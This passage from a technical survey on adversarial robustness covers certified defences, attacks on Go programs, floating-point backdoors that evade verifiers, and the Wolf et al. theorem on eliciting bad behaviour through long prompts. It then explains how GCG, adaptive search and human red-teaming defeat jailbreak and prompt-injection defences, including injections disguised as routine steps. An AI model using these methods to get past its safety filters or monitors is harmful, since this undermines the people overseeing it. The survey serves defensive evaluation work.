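Even if a robust network exists, ordinary training may not produce it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved this for certain two-label tasks in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. If the number of layers and the number of neurons in each are fixed in advance, then given enough examples, training will with high probability fail to produce the robust network.

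- Some network with this architecture labels every training and test example correctly.
- For every network with this architecture, a single tiny change to at most two input values produces wrong answers on at least a chosen number $q$ of those examples.
- A ReLU network of a different size labels every example correctly and keeps its answers in a small region around each one.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot cure instability while the architecture stays fixed, and that more data can make it worse. The size of the stable network has to depend on the data. They say that a cure requires a different method, but do not claim that instability is incurable. In a further theorem, they describe networks that are near-best solutions to standard training problems but that no algorithm can compute with probability better than one half.

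The required number of examples limits how far the theorem applies to real networks. If the hidden layers have $N_1, \ldots, N_{L-1}$ neurons, the training and test examples together must number at least

$$C\,q^{3/2}\bigl[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\bigr]^{3/2},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. Assume for illustration that $C = 1$ and $q = 1$. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons then needs about 32,000 examples, which is realistic. One with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons needs about $10^{30}$, which nobody will ever collect.

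The stable network is also stable only against very small perturbations. The guaranteed radius is $(Cn)^{-4}$, where $n$ is the number of training or test examples, whichever is larger, divided by the allowed probability of failure. If $C = 1$, the larger set has 1,000 examples and the allowed probability of failure is 10%, the radius is $10^{-16}$, far smaller than one step in a pixel's value. So the theorem does not prove that a deep road-sign network must be fragile, or that a usefully robust one exists.

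The certified networks described earlier are better evidence on whether useful networks must be breakable, because each certificate for a correct answer is a counterexample to the claim that every useful network has an adversarial example near every input. These certificates don't establish how large a certified radius future networks can reach at the same accuracy.

### When the attacker's computation matters

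An attacker with limited computation may be unable to find an adversarial example even when one exists. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg and colleagues used this fact to modify a natural learning problem so that a classifier could resist such attackers.

Suppose, for example, that a camera signs its photographs and the road-sign classifier rejects any photograph without a valid digital signature. An ordinary attacker can alter the picture but cannot forge a signature, so the worst they can do is cause a rejection. An attacker with unlimited computation could try every signature until one worked. Because an altered photograph with a valid forged signature exists, no certificate could cover it, even though no realistic attacker would ever find it. The signature backdoors described earlier use the same asymmetry against the defender.

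For a deployed system, this kind of guarantee may be as useful as a certificate. Garg and colleagues also proved that the guarantee requires computational hardness, so it would fail if the underlying mathematical problems were easy to solve. They leave open whether anyone can achieve it for natural problems such as image classification, where the photographs have no signatures.

Limited computation can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck et al., 2018) describes tasks for which robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. On such a task, a developer with only enough computation for ordinary training may get an accurate but fragile classifier even though a robust one exists. This fragility is evidence about how much computation learning takes and does not show that robustness is impossible.

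Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the difficulty of the two sides' problems for ReLU networks. An attacker has to solve

$$\exists\, x' \in A(x): \quad F(x') \neq F(x),$$

which means finding one altered input that gets a different answer. This is NP-hard. A developer who wants to guarantee robustness during training has to solve

$$\exists\, w \;\; \forall\, x' \in A(x): \quad F_w(x') = y,$$

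which means finding weights $w$ that give the correct label $y$ for every permitted alteration. Marro and Lombardi proved that this is hard for a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, even for a single example. Most computer scientists believe that this class contains problems harder than any in NP, because a proposed solution is itself difficult to check. Marro and Lombardi offer the gap as a reason why attackers so often defeat published defences.

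The asymmetry reverses if the defender waits until an input arrives. In the Counter-Attack method, the defender attacks each input to see whether a small change alters the network's answer. This check is again NP-hard. To evade it, an attacker must find an input that the network gets wrong and whose answer no small change alters, which is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard.

These results describe worst cases. Finding adversarial examples is NP-hard in general, but gradient descent routinely finds them on ordinary networks. Attackers can also obtain large certificates for wrong answers, as the Shadow Attack did. Computational hardness does not stop an attacker with unlimited computation.

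### Eliciting forbidden behaviour with a long prompt

Distance theorems do not apply to an attacker who may write any prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result for this case. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text, and split it into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

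The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the average score of sentences from $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, so after any amount of text drawn from $P_-$, the next sentence must on average provide more than a fixed amount $\beta$ of evidence for $P_-$ over $P_+$, measured as the log of the ratio of their probabilities.

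If $\alpha$ is greater than zero and these conditions hold, then for any margin, however small, there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma$ plus that margin. The mechanism is the ordinary updating of probabilities. After a prompt $s$, the ratio of the two weights becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Each sentence of a prompt written in the style of the badly behaved part increases this ratio. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence contributes evidence of exactly 1, multiplying the ratio by about 2.7, the two parts have roughly equal weight after 14 sentences, and the badly behaved part has more than 99% of the weight after 19. If the developer makes the bad behaviour another million times rarer, the attacker needs only about 14 more sentences. Under these assumptions, training that makes a behaviour very rare is therefore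 a weak defence.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result, under further assumptions, to models protected by a fixed opening instruction and to conversations with short messages. Another version covers systems that generate several answers and return the best-behaved one. The researchers also used their method to construct prompts that misaligned real models from the LLaMA family.

The theorem has several ways out.

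If $\alpha$, the weight of the badly behaved part of the model, is zero, the prompt has nothing to amplify. This is hard to arrange, because a standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. But the theorem requires more than positive probability. The model must have a persistent badly behaved part that it continues once the text has started to resemble that part's output. A model that produced a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, at random and regardless of what came before, would not meet this condition, because no prompt could make the harmful sentence more likely.

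The proof allows prompts of any length, although Wolf and colleagues note that the definitions can account for a model's finite context. In the example above, a ten-sentence limit would leave the badly behaved part with a weight of only about 2%. The limit would have to cover the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread the text over many messages. Even then, a shorter prompt of a different kind may work, because the theorem describes only one way to elicit the behaviour.

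**Safeguards outside the model.** The theorem concerns the text that the model itself generates. A separate classifier could block the prompt or the answer. The prompt may be easy to detect because it imitates bad behaviour. The theorem does not show how well such a classifier would work, and the cryptographic results are a reason to be cautious about filters much weaker than the model.

### Attacks on Go programs

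Experiments with the board game Go show how well high skill and a change of architecture protect a system in practice. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each step of that search is called a visit.

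The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The first version of this program made KataGo pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind. After only 20.4 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, the program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

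Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. The attacker nevertheless loses to human amateurs. Training it took 2,223 processor-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

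People can use the trick as well. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic, weak-looking play, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is anecdotal but consistent with the earlier experiment.

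#### Defended programs and transformers

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions containing such rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

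The table gives their results for ring attacks, including some from Wang and colleagues. It shows the attacker's computation as a percentage of the computation used to train the program under attack. Tseng and colleagues put the figure for the original attack at 10% instead of 14%.

| Program under attack | Attacker's computation | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
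| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained for longer | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained for longer still | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The figure for the transformer is high because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer for only 563 processor-days and counted all the computation its attacker inherited from the original attacker. The attacker's additional training took about 409 processor-days, less than the transformer's training. The transformer played at roughly the level of top human professionals when given 32,768 visits, so the attack did not depend on a weak opponent.

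The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences worked much better against familiar attacks than against new ones, and the new rings looked only slightly different to a human. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. An attacker could trick it into giving away two stones at a critical moment, and won 91% of games this way at 512 visits.

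Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) improved the architecture further in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that the other defended programs failed.

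Convolutional networks and transformers both fail, which suggests that neither architecture is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never encounter the strange positions that an attacker creates. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

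None of this rules out a robust Go program. Amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, so good play does not require the weakness. Go is also a finite game when its rules forbid repeated positions, so at least one colour has a strategy that never loses. Nobody knows how to compute that strategy, because there are about $10^{172}$ possible positions.

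## Where a certificate stops protecting a deployed system

Nobody has a certificate for a Go program, but a manufacturer could have one for a road-sign classifier. The manufacturer would still have to check how much protection it gives once the classifier is in a car. The proof covers a mathematical function on a stated set of inputs. The car's computer only approximates that function, and an attacker can use inputs outside the set.

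### Rounding errors in the certified radius

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round almost every result. Rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, and adversarial examples may lie in the gap. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built an attack that searches this gap.

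The attacker knows the weights and the certified radius. They find the direction in which another label is nearest and move the input that way by the certified radius. They then try thousands of inputs that differ only in the last stored digits, until one gets a different label and still counts as inside the radius.

Some verifiers only check whether a radius that the user proposes can be certified. To test these, Jin and his co-authors moved an image in tiny steps until its label changed, then ran the verifier with the distance travelled as the radius, which a sound verifier would never certify.

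Rounding also affects the measured size of the attacker's change. The ordinary test measures this size with standard software, while the strict test counts an attack as successful only if a guaranteed upper limit on the true size is within the certified radius.

| Certified model | Attack success, ordinary test | Attack success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
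| Linear classifiers of handwritten digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Small neural network, bound propagation | 2.6% | not tested |
| Neural network with ordinary weights, optimisation solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Neural network with hidden-layer weights forced positive, same solver | 60.76% | not tested |
| Randomised smoothing with a stated error probability of 0.1%, highest rate | 21.11% | not tested |

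The strict test removes nearly all the successful attacks on the digit classifiers, so most of those successes probably came from rounding errors in the measured distance. The neural network figures might fall in the same way. The smoothing result shows that a stated error probability covers only sampling error, not rounding error.

The practical harm is often small. If a camera delivers colour values in 256 levels, an attacker cannot adjust the thirteenth decimal place of a pixel. A manufacturer who needs protection up to a distance of 0.5 is also unaffected if a radius of 0.66 is wrong by a ten-trillionth. But subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius does not prove that the result is safe, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and how many operations the computer performs. Jin and colleagues produced errors of around 1,000 with inputs in the billions, and report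 that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples even 0.1 inside the computed radius.

Their remedy is to calculate the radius with intervals. The program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up at each step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success on the random linear classifiers to zero. They proved that the remedy works for any method that is sound in exact arithmetic and whose operations all have such interval versions.

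### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

A correctly rounded certificate can still describe the wrong program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove things about the network in exact arithmetic, while users run a floating-point version whose output depends on the order of its additions. In the usual 64-bit format, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$, so adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again. As a result,

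$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

The order of additions varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. The order can also vary between runs because parallel processors divide the work.

A dishonest trainer can exploit the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose one neuron adds up 512 ones, adds $2^{53}$ and then subtracts $2^{53}$. Adding in that order gives 512. If the computer starts with $2^{53}$ instead, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. The trainer connects this neuron to a backdoor that gives wrong labels whenever the result is 0. The attack needs no special input, because the order of addition on the computer running the network triggers the backdoor.

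Szász and colleagues built five networks of this type from a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. One of them, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, kept that accuracy when it received ten images at a time, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks. All eight detected the easiest order-based backdoor, but none detected the one with 512 ones or a backdoor triggered by switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The backdoor with 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so the verifiers missed a possible failure there that nobody has observed. The precision backdoor worked as its designers intended.

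A sound certificate protects the bank that bought its loan classifier from Snoogle against backdoors within the certified radius only if the proof covers the arithmetic on the bank's own machines. An honest trainer would have no reason to include such a neuron, but the order of operations can matter in honestly trained networks too. Szász and his co-authors cite a 2025 demonstration by Shanmugavelu and colleagues that reordering the operations is enough to create adversarial inputs.

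A manufacturer can avoid the problem by fixing the hardware, the library, the numerical precision and the order of operations. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order and rounding rules. If the order varies, the bounds have to cover every order, and Szász and co-authors suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. The manufacturer can also use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Any later change to the arithmetic requires a new proof. Jin and co-authors note that a verifier designed for floating-point networks may be wrong about a quantised one, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

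### Error probability over many queries

The error probability $\alpha$ of a smoothing certificate applies to one run on one input, and resubmitting an input counts as a new run. Over $Q$ queries, the expected number of false certificates is at most $Q\alpha$.

Suppose attackers and ordinary users together submit 660,000 images during the classifier's life. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the expected number of false certificates is at most 660. With $\alpha = 0.00000001$, it is at most 0.0066, so the chance of even one false certificate is below 1%.

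The smaller error probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest certifiable radius falls from about $3.8\sigma$ to about $3.6\sigma$. The loss is small because this limit depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$. About 2.7 times as many copies would restore it. For the stop-sign photograph with 99,100 votes out of 100,000, the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.15. A manufacturer who wants a total error of at most $\delta$ over the product's life can therefore set $\alpha = \delta/Q$.

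The figure of 660 is a ceiling on false certificates, and successful attacks would probably be rarer. Most false certificates would overstate the radius only slightly, and the formula assumes the worst possible base classifier, so an image with a false certificate may still have no adversarial example within the stated radius. But the ceiling applies only if the defender draws new noise for every query and keeps it secret. If the system reuses noise and an attacker learns it, the attacker can search privately for an image that scores unusually well with that noise, and $\alpha$ no longer limits the risk. Deterministic certificates, such as those from Lipschitz bounds, have no error probability to add up across queries.

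### Changes outside the certified set

The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues and the certificate-guided attack of Cullen and colleagues both worked by moving images beyond the certified radius.

Simple changes can move an image outside the set. In the 32-by-32 photograph of a stop sign, brightening every colour value by a tenth of its range moves the image a distance of 5.5. A 6-by-6-pixel sticker that turns black pixels white moves it 10.4, although it covers less than 4% of the picture. The largest radius in the published results above was 3, for larger photographs. A manufacturer who expects stickers or changes in lighting needs a certificate for a set defined by sticker size or brightness.

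Some systems can enforce the limit themselves. If the bank takes a customer's age and income from its own records, the customer can choose only the requested amount, so a proof that covers every possible amount covers everything the customer can do. The road-sign classifier cannot enforce a limit this way because it has no access to the unaltered sign.

### Why distance fails for language

Yang and colleagues found that, in the image datasets they measured, images of different classes were much further apart than the usual attacks can move them. Prompts have no such gap if distance is the number of changed words. Changing one word turns "How do I kill a process?", an ordinary computing question, into "How do I kill a neighbour?" A filter certified against every one-word change to the first prompt must give both prompts the same label, so it must mislabel one. An attacker can also completely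 reword the second question, or translate it, without changing its meaning.

Whether a request is harmful can also depend on facts outside the text. A parent and a poisoner may ask in the same words which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, so no measure of distance between prompts can distinguish their requests.

Smoothing is also hard to apply to a language model's output, because it counts votes for labels and the model rarely writes the same answer twice. Defenders therefore use a judge, usually another program, to label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The certificate then covers the judge's label, which can be wrong. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) add in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing needs many runs per prompt and applies largely to classification. A smoothed model also performs only as well as the original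 does on damaged text.

The paper's own certificates avoid the repeated runs but cover only random changes. The paper treats typos and formatting changes as random noise and calculates a limit on how far they will shift the model's internal values. The limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This helps a company whose customers type carelessly, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who will search for a typo that changes the answer even if only one in a million does.

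### Erase-and-check

A defender can avoid the question of meaning by certifying only against added text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on every shortened version and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

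Suppose the attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request. If the filter flags the original request, the defence is therefore certified to reject the attacked prompt, whichever tokens the attacker chose and even if the search budget was unlimited.

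It becomes expensive if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a received prompt of 100 tokens containing up to three insertions, the defender has to try every way of deleting three or fewer tokens:

$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751.$$

Each extra check is also another chance to reject an innocent prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of shortened innocent prompts and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 19% of innocent prompts with 21 checks. With 166,751 checks, it would reject about 15% even if it made only one mistake per million checks. Real mistakes are not independent, because the shortened versions resemble each other, so the true rejection rate could be much lower.

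In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with erase-and-check on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Erase-and-check cut GCG's success rate on harmful prompts from 84.2% to 12.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5% to 88.5% and raised the time per answer from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds. Successful attacks do not contradict the certificate, because the filter may fail to flag the original request or the attacker may add more tokens than the defender deletes. The guarantee follows from the argument above, although Cheng and her co-authors call erase-and-check heuristic.

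The certificate does not cover rewording. An attacker who rephrases the request so that the filter misses it does not need to add anything.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

GCG's added strings often look like gibberish, and small typing errors tend to break them. SmoothLLM, a defence Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes a share of the characters in each. A language model answers all the copies, a judge labels the answers, and the system returns one whose label matches the majority.

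Its original guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. An added string is $k$-unstable if it fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption with GCG and with PAIR, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt. On two models with 7 billion parameters each, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

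$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

Changing six characters brings the rate below 5%, but the fitted rate never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change. For changes to a continuous block of characters instead of scattered ones, another fitted curve levels off at about 4.3%.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A string is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, once at least $k$ of its characters have changed, it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Their example has a prompt of 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100. The defender changes 24 characters in each copy, with $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If $X$ is the number of changes that land in the added string, the attack fails on a single copy with probability at least

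$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X \ge k] \approx 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93.$$

Kumarappan and Mehrotra want the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and say that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, ten copies would stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

That figure implies far more certainty than the evidence supports. The formula assumes the copies are independent trials of one string, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. In an extreme case, 5% of strings might survive every change and the other 95% might survive none. The average success rate would still be 5%, but the strings that survive would win every vote, so the defence would stop only 95% of attacks however many copies it made.

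An attacker can also search for strings that still work after random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to these changes, though they accept that an adaptive attack is possible in theory. They also found that PAIR's rewritten prompts need more changes than GCG's strings before they fail, as expected, since readers understand ordinary sentences despite typing errors. Their revised assumption describes the measured attacks more accurately than the original did. But its $\varepsilon$ is estimated from past attacks, so it cannot guarantee anything about an attacker with an unlimited search budget.

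### Two newer certificates

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and the method of Cheng and colleagues both return to assuming a limit on the number of changes, and try to cover every attack within it. Both make many copies of the prompt, hide random parts of each, and take a vote across the copies, because an attacker's few changes will be missing from many of them. *CluCERT* then replaces the hidden words with synonyms, while Cheng and colleagues leave them hidden and train the model to work with the fragments.

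| | CluCERT | Noise-augmented alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | A few words, each replaced by another | A few tokens of the user's text |
| What the attacker may not change | The number of words | The system's instructions and the chat template |
| What the vote decides | A sentiment, a news topic or the answer to a maths problem | Whether to refuse |
| Random copies per prompt | 1,000 | 100,000 |
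| Error probability per prompt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Reported average radius | 1.16 to 3.51 words | About 15 tokens, with 70% of tokens visible |

CluCERT covers word substitutions, such as replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" in a review, which can flip a model's judgement of whether the review is positive. It does not cover an attacker who adds a sentence. Its error probability of 5% per prompt is also high for a deployed system, since 2,000 certified prompts could include up to 100 false certificates on average.

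CluCERT's proof also doesn't fully match its procedure. The method first has a language model keep only the most important words, then computes the radius on those words. Changing one word in the original text might change several of the kept words, and each of those changes counts against the radius. The proof also assumes that hiding a word removes its influence, but a synonym still depends on the word it replaces. If the attacker has written "polite", the copy may contain a synonym of "polite".

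The bound contains another factor, $\gamma$, which should be the highest probability that a prediction changes when one of the attacker's words stays visible. Wang, Jin and co-authors estimate it from the vote on the clean text, assuming that the model's prediction is roughly independent of whether those words are visible. An attacker would choose words for which this assumption is false, so the published radii are better read as estimates than as certificates.

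The threat model of Cheng and her co-authors is closer to a real jailbreak. Their attacker knows the weights and may write any tokens within the limit, while the application keeps its own instructions fixed. The difficulty lies in the mathematics. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a random copy contains none of the attacker's changes. Their theorem certifies a refusal if the share of votes for refusal exceeds the share for compliance by more than $1 - 2\rho$. Their proof, however, arrives at

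$$p_{\text{refuse}} - p_{\text{comply}} > 2 - 2\rho,$$

which is a much stricter condition.

With 70% of the tokens visible, a single changed token is hidden in 30% of the copies, so $\rho = 0.3$. The theorem's stated condition is a lead of more than 0.4, but the proof requires more than 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1. An example shows that the stricter condition is correct here. Suppose the model refuses every copy of the clean prompt but complies with any copy containing one particular token. If the attacker swaps in that token, 70% of the copies contain it and compliance wins the vote. Without further knowledge of the model, nobody can certify that setting against even one changed token, so the reported average of about 15 tokens does not follow.

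Hiding more of the prompt makes a certificate possible but lowers the model's accuracy. With 10% of the tokens visible, the condition from the proof allows a radius of at most six tokens, compared with the reported median of 28. At that setting the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. With 90% visible it scored 68.3%.

The attack results do not depend on the faulty theorem. With 70% of the tokens visible, GCG succeeded on 1.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 84.2% on the undefended model. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1%. These results are good evidence about GCG and the other attacks in the experiment, but, like any attack test, they do not guarantee robustness against attacks that were not tried.

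Even a corrected certificate of this type would not apply to prompt injection by email, because the attacker writes the entire message and there is no clean version to count changed tokens against.

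## Testing with a limited attack budget and what a failed attack shows

No certificate covers an assistant that reads email, but its developer can still attack it and count how many attacks succeed. One successful attack proves that the assistant is vulnerable, while a series of failed attacks may mean that it is robust, or only that the testers were not very good.

### How to run an adaptive test

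Suppose a company wants to know whether a stranger's email can make its AI assistant send a confidential file to an outside address. A careful test goes as follows.

1. The testers fix the goal and the attacker's access. "The assistant sends the file" is a usable goal because anyone can check the outgoing mail, while "the assistant behaves badly" leaves room for argument. Access covers whether the attacker knows the assistant's instructions, sees its replies or has its weights.
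2. They adapt the attack to the defence. If a detector screens incoming mail, they look for emails that fool the detector and the assistant together, as Carlini and Wagner did with images.
3. They use several kinds of attack, and they recruit people as well as programs.
4. They raise the budget until extra effort stops producing new successes.
5. They report the success rate at each budget, with the number of attempts and the computation or working hours behind it.

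*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into four families. Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to choose which tokens to change. They are very effective on images, but text cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, and Nasr and colleagues call them unreliable for language models. In reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model writes the attacks and is trained to produce more like the ones that scored well. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model rewrite the most promising ones. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system by hand.

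All three automated families repeatedly propose a text, score the target's response, and keep and revise the best candidates. If the score shows only whether an attempt succeeded, the program cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt and must guess at random. In the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, a separate model therefore graded each response from 1 to 10.

### Twelve defences and more than 500 attackers

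Nasr and his co-authors, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, applied these methods to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The attacks broke all twelve defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

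Eight of the defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an AI agent reads planted instructions. The search could make up to 800 queries per task. The table covers seven of these defences, each combined with two models, and gives the results as shares of attacked tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
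|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers also tried both on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded on 1% of tasks with Spotlighting and 4% with Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded on 99% with either. MetaSecAlign on its own is the eighth defence. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%.

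Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that screen text for attacks. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the assistant had to complete before it could answer the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many innocent messages, as some of these detectors already did. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard.

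MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the text it was reading. When MELON was used to defend Llama 3.3, an open model, the search attack succeeded on 76% of tasks without any information about how the defence worked. After the researchers gave it a full description, it quickly found instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, and it succeeded on 95% of tasks. Keeping the defence secret had therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points.

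A reinforcement-learning attack defeated the remaining four defences. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, an automatically optimised safety instruction, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to resist injections. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text can distract a model from repeating a secret word. The attack passed this check every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

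These twelve defences are not a random sample, and the researchers warn that the figures for different defences are not always comparable. They left out systems that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because injections are bound to fail against them in most of the tasks. But the result is strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor predictor of the success rate for adaptive attacks.

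The experiment also shows that when a curve levels off, one method has stopped finding attacks but others may still succeed, so testers need to see the curve flatten for every method they can run. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that people also attacked, it had succeeded on 69% after 800 queries, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them could try each case while the search ran once, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent searches would do better. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

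### What counts as a success

It is simple to check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the tester only has to compare two labels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that no such simple check exists for language models, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Testers usually use another language model to judge the answers instead. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. An attack can also fool the judge as well as the target. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge will get an excellent score whether or not it works, and the score is necessarily perfect if the filter and the judge are the same model.

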